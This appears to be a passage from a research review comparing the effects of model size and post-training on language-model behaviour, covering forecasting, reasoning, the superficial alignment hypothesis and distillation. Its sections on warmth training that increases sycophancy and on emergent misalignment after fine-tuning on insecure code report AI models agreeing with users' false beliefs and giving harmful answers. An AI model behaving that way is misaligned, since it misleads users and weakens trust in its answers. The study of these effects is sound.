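Most of the reversal seems to come from how the models present their answers. Li also scored the answers with a looser rule for finding the final number. Under that rule, the 7B score falls by 4.9 points for SimPO, to about 80.9 per cent, and rises by 3.9 points for supervised fine-tuning, to about 80.3 per cent. The gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 9.4 points to less than 1. The dip at 3B has a similar cause, since the 3B starting model scores 10.7 per cent by the strict rule and 62.9 per cent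 by the looser one. Size therefore largely changed which algorithm taught the expected layout, a habit of presentation much like the formats in *Echo Chamber*.

In a separate test at 1.5B, Li compared ordinary DPO with 19 alternative preference losses, running each five times. DPO averaged 49.8 per cent. The best alternative scored 53.9, but after correction for the number of comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, scoring 11.5 points lower. Li concludes that the choice of loss function changes the score by about 1 point, compared with about 50 for model size and 10 for the general kind of training.

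The estimate of 1 point is too low for some choices, since SimPO differs from DPO by far more than that at 1.5B. The test could also have missed real improvements. DPO's score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so with five runs each, an equally variable alternative would have had to beat it by roughly 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. The repeats were also not fully independent, because a software fault gave twelve of the twenty methods the data in the same order each time, and each of those methods finished with identical losses in all five runs.

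These results are for accuracy in mathematics, where we would expect size to matter most, and they cover a fourteenfold range of sizes, from 0.5B to 7B. At 1.5B, the best and worst algorithms were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only about half a point apart on harder mathematics problems and on general reasoning.

The loss function is also only one part of a post-training recipe. Every run used the same problems and started from models that already had Alibaba's post-training. No run varied the kind of example, such as by using warm replies instead of blunt ones. Li's small estimate for the loss function therefore does not mean that post-training has little effect on how a model converses.

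The benefit of a fixed training procedure can also shrink as models get larger. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that, with the same 32B reward model and training strategy, the average performance gain fell from 4.4 to 1.9 per cent as the trained model grew from 9B to 200B. The larger models may have had less room to improve on those tests.

### Training for warmth

Of these experiments, the one in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) is the closest to ordinary conversation. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations containing 3,667 chatbot replies and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to sound warmer without changing its content. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. A measure of warm language rose in all five models, mostly during the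 first two passes through the data, so the researchers tested the models after the second pass.

The models also became less accurate, although nothing in the instructions for the rewriting asked for mistakes. Across four sets of questions with checkable answers, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average:

| Questions | Increase in errors (points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
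| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The gap in error rate between warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for example by suggesting London when asking for the capital of France. It was 11.9 points when the user stated no belief but sounded sad. Warmth training therefore increased factual sycophancy as well as ordinary error.

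Ibrahim and colleagues report that accuracy fell in every model after warmth training. This is compatible with the finding that larger instruction-tuned models give up correct answers less often. A 70B model can make fewer mistakes than an 8B model both before and after the training, even if both make more mistakes afterward.

The evidence that the effect is equally large in small and large models is much weaker. The main analysis estimates one average increase for all five models. Accuracy fell much further in Qwen2.5 32B than in GPT-4o, but those models differ in far more than parameter count. The two Llama models are the only pair from one family, and the 8B one also lost 8.6 points on a test of broad knowledge, which none of the others did. Some of its extra errors may therefore reflect lost knowledge instead of a stronger tendency to please users.

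The top of the size range is also uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues say their models range from 8 billion to trillions of parameters. The upper figure must refer to GPT-4o, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) uses an outside estimate of 200 billion for that model.

A control experiment makes it fairly clear that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the errors. The researchers rewrote the same replies in a cold, direct style and trained three of the models on them, keeping the model sizes, conversations and method the same. The resulting error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. (The 2025 preprint had this control for only two models.) System prompts that asked for warmth also reduced accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than that of warmth training.

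### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow harmful task can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that the effect occurs across model families and sizes. Later studies have reached different conclusions about whether larger models are more prone to it.

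Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, with the same settings throughout, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour on prompts outside the subject of the training data. If a model shows a behaviour in a share r₀ of its replies before fine-tuning and r₁ afterwards, the score is

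score = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

A rise from 20 to 40 per cent, for example, is a quarter of the largest rise possible and scores 0.25. The table gives the average score over all behaviours, the score for sycophancy, and the change in the share of replies that made sense:

| Model | Average score | Sycophancy | Coherent replies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.438 | −23.0 |
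| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.127 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.223 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.116 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.005 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.173 | −12.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.011 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.1 |

Tripling the size of Gemma 3 changed the average by 0.003, and quadrupling the size of Qwen3 lowered it by 0.039. Models of similar size from different developers differed much more. Ministral 3 14B scored 0.345 higher than Gemma 3 12B, although the experimenters had fine-tuned both in the same way. The difference must come from the developers' earlier pretraining, post-training or network design.

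The extreme scores need some caution. Ministral 3 14B lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so incompetence may account for part of its score. LoRA reaches fewer of the important parts of Qwen3.8 27B's unusual architecture, so the same settings may have trained it more weakly. The averages also hide some differences by size. Fine-tuning hardly affected sycophancy in Gemma 3 4B but raised it noticeably in the 12B model, while false claims rose more in the 4B model. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

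Schreiber and Goldstein tested a much wider range of sizes and reached the opposite conclusion about size. They fine-tuned one version each of GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters on insecure code, and another version on secure code. A judging model scored the replies from 0 to 10 for alignment, and they took the difference in scores between the two versions as the effect of the insecure code. This difference correlated with size at 0.67, and at 0.90 when they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of code.

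The code result depends on the very largest models. Among the open models, only Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, became significantly misaligned in both training runs. Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70B, so the two studies could both be right if size matters mainly beyond that point. When trained on bad medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned to some degree. But many of the test questions concerned safety and harm, so the medical advice was closer than the code to the behaviour the test measured.

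Depending on the training data, a researcher comparing Qwen3 8B and 32B could find that misalignment rises with size, falls with it or doesn't depend on it. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Chua and colleagues in which training on medical data produced misalignment in about 42 per cent of the 32B model's answers and at most 9 per cent of the 8B model's. The same researchers found none in the 32B model after training on insecure code. On average across the 13 datasets of Domingues and colleagues, the 8B model was slightly more affected than the 32B model.

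A comparison at one size, 671 billion parameters, suggests that earlier post-training matters too. Training on insecure code lowered alignment by 3.7 points in DeepSeek-V3.1, which DeepSeek had already post-trained, but by 1.8 points in its base model. The models that started out better aligned lost more, even after adjustment for size. Base models may lose less partly because they have less good behaviour to lose.

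### How far the training has gone

Another, more basic weakness of the correlation with size is that the amount of training was not really equal across models. Schreiber and Goldstein set the learning rate separately for each model, following standard rules of thumb. In GPT-4o, reducing the learning rate to 3 per cent of the default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment but kept nearly all of the skill at writing insecure code.

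Even with suitable learning rates, some models learn more than others in the same number of steps. The researchers saved each open model at intervals over about 40 steps and looked for the last point before misalignment became significant. That point was step 8 in both runs for DeepSeek-V3.1, steps 24 and 12 for Qwen3 235B, and step 28 for Llama 3.1 70B in the one run where misalignment appeared. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learnt at least 93 per cent of what it would learn about writing insecure code. If the researchers had stopped every model at that level of skill, much of the difference between the largest model and the smaller ones would probably have disappeared.

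We can therefore expect a training set to affect models of different sizes most uniformly when every example shows the behaviour directly and even the smallest model can copy it. Warm replies meet both conditions, and all five models became warmer. In *Echo Chamber*, the reward did not specify a format, so the result depended on what each model could already do. Google's extra fine-tuning against sycophancy probably failed at 8B for a related reason, since copying the right responses was not enough without the knowledge behind them.

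Side effects are harder to predict than the behaviour the examples display, because they can appear after a model has learnt the main task. When comparing side effects across sizes, matching how much the models have learnt is probably better than matching their training settings. Ibrahim and colleagues did something like this with GPT-4o. They could not give it the same settings as the open models, so they adjusted its learning rate until its warmth rose in a similar way. This made the comparison of errors fairer than identical settings might have.

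## Forecasting and reasoning tasks in which size counts for more

In Li's experiments on school mathematics, model size changed scores far more than the choice of loss function did. We might expect size to matter more for tasks with right answers, such as mathematics problems, than for conversation, where there is usually no single right way to talk to someone. Studies of forecasting, reasoning and recall mostly support this, although a larger model does not always do better.

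### Forecasting an epidemic that turns

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, crossed size with post-training in a single family. They took Llama 3.1 at 70B and 405B, each as a base model and as Meta's instruction-tuned version, and had all four forecast the same 100 simulated epidemics. In the simulation, the number of new infections on a given day is

new infections = β × S × I / N

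where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I the number infected, N the population and β the transmission rate. Infections grow exponentially at first. On a random day between 70 and 149, a public-health intervention cuts β by 30 to 70 per cent, and cases peak and decline. The models saw only the first 60 days and forecast up to 210 days ahead. As a control, they also forecast 100 series that rose in a straight line and never crashed.

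Each prompt was a list of numbers, with no instructions or mention of disease. Every model continued the list ten times, and the spread of the ten continuations was its forecast. This method comes from *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (2023). It suits the comparison because base models don't reliably follow instructions.

Merrill and colleagues scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score:

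CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the probability that the forecast gives to a result of z or less, y is the true result, and the term in square brackets is 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 0. Suppose the true result is 100 cases. A forecast that gives equal chances to 100 and 1,100 scores 0.25 × 1,000, or 250. If the higher figure were 100,100, the score would be 25,000. A wild overestimate is penalized heavily because the score has no upper limit.

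The errors 210 days ahead were as follows. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series:

| Llama 3.1 model | Median error | Trimmed mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 |
| 70B instruction-tuned | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405B instruction-tuned | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

Larger size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and each increased the other's harmful effect (p < 0.0001). The simulated populations had at most a million people, so the forecasts behind the last figure in the table were for far more cases than there were people to infect.

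In 41 of the 100 epidemics, the instruction-tuned 70B model's error was at least ten times that of the 70B base model. At 405B, the same was true in 63. These figures count only the epidemics in which post-training greatly increased the error, not those in which both versions simply forecast poorly. The increase from 41 to 63 understates how much worse the instruction-tuned 405B model was than the instruction-tuned 70B model, because the 405B base model had larger errors to begin with.

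At 16 days ahead, when few of the interventions had started, neither instruction-tuned model had a tenfold error on any epidemic. At 90 days ahead, the 70B model had tenfold errors on 27 per cent of epidemics and the 405B model on 51 per cent.

On the straight-line control, neither model size produced a tenfold inflation at 210 days on any series. The trimmed mean error was 6.0 for the 70B base model, 7.3 for its instruction-tuned version and 5.8 for both 405B models. The larger models were slightly more accurate here, and post-training raised the error slightly at 70B but not at 405B.

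Whether size or post-training worsened the epidemic forecasts more depends on the average used. By the median, size had the greater effect. The larger size multiplied the error by about 3.6 in the base models and 100 in the instruction-tuned ones, while post-training multiplied it by 1.2 at 70B and 34 at 405B. By the trimmed mean, which gives more weight to very large errors, post-training had the greater effect. It multiplied the error by 360 at 70B, while size multiplied it by 22 in the base models.

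### Why the larger models did worse

The control in the Llama experiment has neither the exponential growth nor the crash of the epidemics. To separate the effects of these two features, Merrill and colleagues tested about 30 models from several developers, ranked by a general index of benchmark scores. More capable models forecast the epidemics worse (rank correlation −0.62) but did better on straight-line series that crashed (0.61), so a crash alone is not enough to make the stronger models worse. The researchers think these models recognise exponential growth more readily and extrapolate it further, which raises their highest estimates without changing their lowest.

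Given Brazilian price data from 1985 to 1989, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise prices but still followed the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

Changing the prompt sometimes helped. Telling the models that the trend might not continue made no clear difference for COVID-19 or hyperinflation. But when the prompt named the country and start date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation between capability and accuracy rose from −0.49 to 0.39.

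Changing the scoring rule can also reverse the result. In forecasts about a strategy game, more capable models did worse by CRPS (−0.51) but better (0.50) when the researchers scored the same forecasts only on whether a value would exceed a threshold. In the invented example above, both forecasts give a 50 per cent chance of more than 500 cases, so they would score equally on that question even though one has a CRPS a hundred times higher.

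The Llama result is a limited comparison of sizes because it covers only two sizes from one family, and Meta used the 405B model to improve the post-training of the 70B one. The instruction-tuned models were also asked to continue a list of numbers without the chat format they were trained on. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the interaction might not appear with ordinary prompts.

In the earlier *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, the chat versions of Llama 2 also usually forecast worse than their base models. In contrast to the later result, though, forecasts tended to improve with size. The earlier paper used different series, most of which presumably did not combine explosive growth with a sudden reversal. Larger models can also do worse on tasks other than forecasting. *Inverse Scaling* presents 11 datasets from a public contest to find such tasks.

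### Tracking what someone else believes

Size had a more familiar effect on a test of false beliefs. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open-weight models short stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. In one story, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge while he is out. The story ends with "David thinks the wine is in the", which the model should complete with "garage". In another version, David is there when she moves it, so the right answer is "fridge".

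The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave the two places, across 192 versions of 12 stories. Guessing would be right half the time. The models averaged 56.4 per cent, the best reached 74.5 and people scored 82.7.

A regression predicted each model's accuracy from the logarithm of its parameter count, the logarithm of its number of training tokens, and whether it was instruction-tuned. Only parameter count had a significant coefficient. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 4 to 12. The three predictors together explained 44 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

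This is weaker evidence against an effect of post-training than it may seem. Like the regression in the sycophancy study, this one doesn't compare one developer's instruction tuning with another's. It also assumes that tuning has the same effect at every size, but in the sycophancy tests the truth margin grew much faster with size in tuned models than in untuned ones. And the 41 models come from only five families, one of which, Pythia, has no instruction-tuned versions.

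The test format may have slightly lowered the tuned models' scores. When Trott and colleagues presented the stories as questions in the chat format the 21 instruction-tuned models normally use, average accuracy rose from 59.4 to 62 per cent, about the gain the regression predicts from doubling the parameter count, though the best models did not improve.

Comparisons within the sample also suggest that tuning had little effect on the strongest models. OLMo 2 13B was at the top both as a base model and after instruction tuning. Accuracy did not keep rising with size. OLMo 2 32B scored lower than the 13B model, as did all the larger models tested separately, including Llama 3 70B at 73.4 per cent.

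When Trott and colleagues compared the models story by story, those from the same family still gave similar patterns of answers. Two models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes, so models of the same size may not reason alike even if size predicts their scores.

Models were more likely to attribute a false belief to a story character who "thinks" an object is somewhere than to one who looks for it there. People have the same bias, and it was stronger on average in larger models. The bias is closer to a tendency than a skill, so the distinction between tendencies and skills is not a perfect guide to where size counts.

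### Remembering which fact belongs to whom

An assistant helping to plan a dinner has to remember which guest is vegetarian and which is allergic to nuts. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested a simple version of this skill in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*. They gave a model a list of names, each paired with a one-word task, and then asked which task went with one of the names. K₅₀ is the number of pairs at which the model's recall has fallen halfway from its level with a single pair to the level of guessing.

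For models with up to 3 billion parameters, K₅₀ followed

K₅₀ = c × N^0.82

where N is the parameter count and c a constant. Doubling the size multiplies the capacity by about 1.8, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 6.6. The fit explained 73 per cent of the variation.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared "old" pretraining recipes, from before 2023, with modern ones, counting the design of the network as part of the recipe. They tested a wider set of 29 models up to 12B with a coarser measure, and the median capacity was 3 pairs for old recipes and 16 for modern ones. At 3B and below, however, recipe had no detectable effect on K₅₀ once the regression included size. If the regression uses natural logarithms, a modern recipe multiplies capacity by an estimated 1.13, with an interval from 0.59 to 1.44.

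That regression has only 11 models from four families, and only three of the models are modern, so Ravulapalli and Chadha call the null result weak. They also had to leave out OLMo 2 1B, a modern model, because it was still above the halfway point at 64 pairs, the longest list in the test, and so had no measurable K₅₀. Including it would probably have raised the estimate for modern recipes, so its absence further weakens the null result.

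Size also explains part of the gap in the wider set. Most of the modern models there have about 7 billion parameters, and most of the old ones have fewer than 3 billion. It can't explain everything, though, because the effect of size itself varied between families:

| Family | Size | Capacity (pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 3, 4, 6, 4, 4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 3, 10, at least 24, 16 |

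Pythia barely improved with 29 times as many parameters, while Qwen2.5 improved greatly but unevenly. The effect of size therefore seems to depend on pretraining. Post-training made no measured difference for OLMo 2 7B, which managed 16 pairs as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and in its final version. The measure is coarse, however, and could have missed a small change.

### What size and training text leave unexplained

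The largest of these comparisons covers only base models. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected 92 of them, from 11 million to 110 billion parameters, and tried to predict their scores on 12 standard tests. One predictor used only parameter count and the number of training tokens. Another could also use details of the network's design and the make-up of the training text, such as the share of computer code. The table gives the average error of the predictions in percentage points for some of the tests, with a simple guess of the median score for comparison:

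| Test | Median score | Size and tokens | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU, five examples) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The extra features reduced the error on every test, by between 3 and 28 per cent. Size and token count account for most of the improvement over guessing the median, with shares of 95 per cent on MMLU and 68 per cent on TruthfulQA, the lowest of any test. These shares somewhat overstate the effect of size and tokens, because they include the effect of anything that tends to go along with scale, such as newer methods. But Liu and colleagues chose the extra features by how much they reduced the prediction error, which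 may make the full predictor look more accurate than it is.

The mix of training text mattered more than most details of the network. Models trained on more code wrote better programs, but those with more than roughly 20 to 25 per cent code did worse on language tasks. Models that tended to produce web-like text when unprompted scored lower on TruthfulQA. These are only correlations, so Liu and colleagues checked them by training several 460M models on different mixtures. The results largely matched, although one measure of truthfulness was slightly better with 50 per cent web text than with 30 per cent.

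TruthfulQA is the closest of these tests to conversational behaviour, and the base models' scores on it differed little. Guessing the median score each time gave an average error of only 3.7 points. Post-training can produce much larger differences on the same questions, as it did for the largest InstructGPT model, though that result used a different scoring method.

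## Why post-training can shape conversation more than size does

There are at least four reasons why models of different sizes might converse alike while models with different post-training do not. Even a small base model may be able to write in many styles, so post-training only has to select one. Developers often train every size on the same responses, which would make the sizes sound alike. Habits such as hedging may require so little knowledge that extra parameters don't matter. The pattern may also come partly from studies that compare models of similar size but very different post-training.

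### Picking a manner the base model already has

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training (which they call alignment) teaches it which of its already learned formats to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model on only 1,000 examples, whose answers were similar in style to one another. On 300 test prompts, people judged its replies to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and at least as good as those from Google's Bard in 58 per cent.

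None of the 1,000 training examples in *LIMA* was a dialogue. In ten test conversations, the researchers graded 45.2 per cent of the model's turns as excellent. When they added 30 dialogues to the training set, the share rose to 76.1 per cent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Ten conversations are a small test, but 30 dialogues are far too few to teach a model to converse from nothing, so most of the ability probably came from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues also trained a 7B model, whose replies did not improve with up to 16 times as much data. They did not compare the two sizes after identical training, so *LIMA* leaves open whether small models learn a conversational style as easily as large ones.

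Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) provided more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had an instruction-tuned model write a reply. For each token in it, they gave the base model the question and the reply up to that point, and checked how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's token. Llama 2 7B ranked that token first at 77.7 per cent of positions and in its top three at 92.2 per cent. Two other pairs of base and tuned models of about the same size gave similar results. Tuning mostly changed stylistic tokens, such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and the start of "Remember", while facts and names usually stayed the same.

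Changing just 8 per cent of tokens can greatly change how a model converses. In a 200-token reply, that would be about 16 tokens, and the detector in the hedging study by Zhang and colleagues counted a reply as hedged if it contained even one matching phrase.

The method also helps the base model, which always continues text that the tuned model began. The changes shrank over the course of a reply, so the base model could apparently keep up an assistant's manner once something else had set it. A prompt can also set that manner. With three sample exchanges and a system prompt, Lin and colleagues got base models to score about as well as tuned ones on open-ended requests.

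### Do the same words change at every size?

All of those token comparisons used models of about 7B. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, compared sizes. They took the positions where tuning had changed the large model's choice, meaning that the new token was outside the base model's top three. They then checked how often the large tuned model's first choice was among the small tuned model's top three:

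| Family | Tuned models | Maths problems | General knowledge | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B and 70B | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B and 27B | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

Fei and colleagues conclude that tuned models of different sizes typically agree at these positions, which is a generous reading of the OLMo figures, since all of them are below half. The table also lacks the most important comparison here, between two models of the same size with different post-training. If two such 7B models also agreed at 70 per cent of positions, the Llama 2 figure would not be evidence that post-training matters more than size.

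The researchers then let a base model write until it was uncertain of the next word, which a small tuned model supplied. These "nudges" made up only about 10 per cent of the text, yet GPT-4o rated the replies to open-ended requests about as highly as those of the large tuned models. In tests of Gemma 2 on maths, knowledge and science questions, using a larger tuned model barely raised scores, while using a larger base model raised them a lot, so a 2B tuned model can evidently supply the openings and transitions that a 27B base model needs.

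Base models with far fewer than 2B parameters may also have the necessary language. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and share the same training data. They generated text to which the 125M model assigned a higher probability than the 30B model did. The text was grammatical and fluent but odd in meaning, as in "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". The researchers infer that small models are already good at language and that scale mainly adds other kinds of knowledge. They did not test conversation, but a model that can write that sentence can presumably also write conversational phrases such as "I'm not sure".

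### Scores that keep rising

The main objection to the superficial alignment hypothesis is that post-training keeps improving a model's abilities long after 1,000 examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing amounts of data for maths, coding, multi-step questions and instruction following. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D as a power law:

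P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each model and task. Every doubling of the data therefore multiplies accuracy by the same factor. Larger models also gained more from the same examples.

They also trained Llama 3 8B on the *LIMA* examples and compared it with a version trained on 1,000 maths problems. The *LIMA* version solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems and the maths version 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o preferred the *LIMA* version's replies 84.4 per cent of the time and the maths version's 0.24 per cent. GPT-4o apparently favoured the chatty replies despite their wrong answers, which is a good reason to doubt the preference scores in *LIMA* as evidence about ability.

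The same experiments do support the hypothesis for manner, though. In both Llama 3 8B and 70B, mistakes of style and format levelled off after about 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning kept falling. The small model learnt the format about as quickly as the large one, although this format, which laid out solutions in sub-questions, is not much like warmth or hedging.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle the argument with a definition. The complexity of a task T at a score δ, for someone who already has a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the score:

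C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, some compressed training data or a few extra weights. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that, with a pretrained model, a short program is enough for many tasks that would otherwise need a long one.

Without adaptation, the base models in the study solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4 per cent, and much longer ones hardly improved on that. Raghavendra's rising curves and the original hypothesis can therefore both be right, because a short program produces the first large gain but the last few points require a much longer one. For instruction following, the 3B, 7B and 32B models all reached their best scores with programs only slightly longer than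 1.25 megabytes. These lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may achieve the same scores.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues' method suggests a test, although they did not measure any conversational habit. We could look for the shortest program that raises a base model's hedging rate from, say, 20 to 50 per cent. The program should be short at every model size if post-training only selects a manner the model already has, but longer for small models if they have to learn to hedge.

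Two other studies support a distinction between manner and skill but find that the two overlap. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found that adjusting only a model's output layer mostly restyled its answers, for example by replacing "The" with "Therefore". This was not enough for reasoning tasks, though Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that adjusting the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated Lin's token comparison on models trained to reason and found that some of the changed words helped to organise calculations and keep track of constraints, so a word like "therefore" may sometimes be part of the reasoning rather than just a matter of style.

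### Learning from the same responses

If a model learns its conversational style from the responses it imitates, models of different sizes would converse similarly after being distilled from the same teacher or fine-tuned on the same dataset.

Students do take on a teacher's style. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that they keep some of the teacher's part-of-speech patterns, such as a determiner followed by an adjective and then a noun. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, used similar patterns to trace models back to DeepSeek's R1. Their method compares a model's text with that of several candidate teachers and picks the one that is unusually close. They tested it on the 1.5B and 7B Qwen models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and on twelve models that other developers had made from those two.

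It picked R1 for all fourteen models, on both conversation and maths prompts, and correctly ruled out R1 for the two Qwen base models. Ten of the twelve later models had been trained further without any new R1 responses, so the style had persisted through reinforcement learning and similar methods.

This is good evidence that two sizes can inherit the same traits, but the traits may be hard to notice. On the conversation prompts, two language model judges attributed at most one of the twelve later models to R1, and an older part-of-speech method did no better. The test also identifies only the closest candidate, so it does not measure how similar the 1.5B and 7B models were to each other, or whether they hedged or agreed with users equally often.

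The language a model answers in is a cruder trait than its manner, so its transfer is easier to see. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a 3B teacher answered science questions under an instruction to use only Spanish, and a 1.5B student learnt from it. The student started to answer in Spanish under most training methods. The exception was on-policy distillation with reverse KL divergence, in which the student writes its own answers and the training penalises tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. Once the student has begun in English, the teacher can still assign high probability to a sensible English continuation, so the training doesn't force the student to switch to Spanish. Distillation therefore need not pass on the teacher's manner, and even if two model families both use it, the different sizes may sound more alike in one family than in the other.

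It is harder to tell whether dispositions such as willingness to help with harmful requests also pass through neutral text. *Imprinting* (2026), which argues that distillation can shift a student's behaviour, has a design well suited to testing this. Three teachers, one trained to accept harmful requests and another to avoid harm, answered the same science and maths questions. The students were trained only on correct answers, which included no harmful requests or refusals.

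The three sizes of Tülu 3 shared their fine-tuning data but not their preference data. If the shared-response explanation is right, they should converse most alike after supervised fine-tuning and less alike after DPO. If they remain equally alike after DPO, the shared responses are probably not the cause of the similarity.

### Habits that need little knowledge

A model can hedge in half of its replies without knowing anything about their subjects, but it needs a large truth margin to keep a correct answer under pressure. In instruction-tuned models, that margin grew with size. This difference would explain why parameter count predicted AI disclosure poorly but factual sycophancy well.

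Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, came close to testing the idea directly. They combined pretraining at one size with fine-tuning at another by adding up log probabilities for each possible next token:

ln p = ln p(large base) + [ln p(small tuned) − ln p(small base)] + constant

The term in brackets is what fine-tuning changed in the small model. Swapping "large" and "small" gives the reverse combination, a small base model with a large model's fine-tuning. The experiments used two generations of Llama and the Falcon models, from 7B to 180B.

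Using a larger model for pretraining mostly made replies more factual, while using a larger model for fine-tuning mostly made them more helpful. A large base model combined with a small model's fine-tuning achieved nearly 70 per cent of the gain in factual accuracy that came from using a large model for both. The result for facts fits the explanation well, but the result for helpfulness is hard to reconcile with it, or with the idea that post-training only picks a manner. If post-training did only that, a small model's fine-tuning should have been nearly as useful as a large one's. One possible reason for the difference is that GPT-4 scored helpfulness by estimating whether a critical user would be satisfied, and such a user presumably cares about substance as well as manner.

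Knowledge can't fully explain sycophancy either, because larger base models were more confident about the facts but did not reliably keep more of their correct answers. Some habits that need no obvious knowledge do vary with size, such as how closely the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models matched a partner's use of function words.

A better test would measure how often a model hedges separately from where it hedges. Suppose an 8B and a 70B model each hedge on 30 of 100 answers, and that 40 of the small model's answers and 20 of the large one's are wrong. If the small model hedges at random, it will hedge on about 12 of its 40 errors. The large model might put 15 of its hedges on its 20 errors. A count of hedges would show no effect of size, although the large model's hedges would be far more useful. If this explanation is right, the hedging rate should depend mainly on the post-training recipe,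 and the placement of hedges should improve with size.

### How much could the choice of models explain?

The hedging study may understate the effect of size, because its models differed in size by at most a factor of about six. If that factor produced the largest size gap, 8.2 points, and hedging kept changing at the same rate per doubling, a factor of about 20 would produce the 13.6-point gap between Meta's version of Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 after DPO. The Tülu 3 models span a wider range. Measuring hedging in the Meta and Tülu versions at 8B, 70B and 405B would show whether the gap between recipes still exceeds the gap between sizes across that range.

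The disclosure results are much harder to explain by size. Even if every fourfold increase in size changed disclosure by 6 points in the same direction, a model would have to be about 80,000 times as large to match the 49-point gap between the two versions of Qwen3 235B. This holds only for the original prompts, since adding one sentence of permission produced very large gaps between sizes in two families.

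### Which explanations can hold together

The idea that post-training selects a manner is compatible with the idea that models learn from shared responses. Pretraining would give models of every size a range of possible manners, and training on the same responses would select the same one in each model. Knowledge would still matter for behaviour that depends on being right. A poor choice of models to compare could exaggerate the result without creating it.

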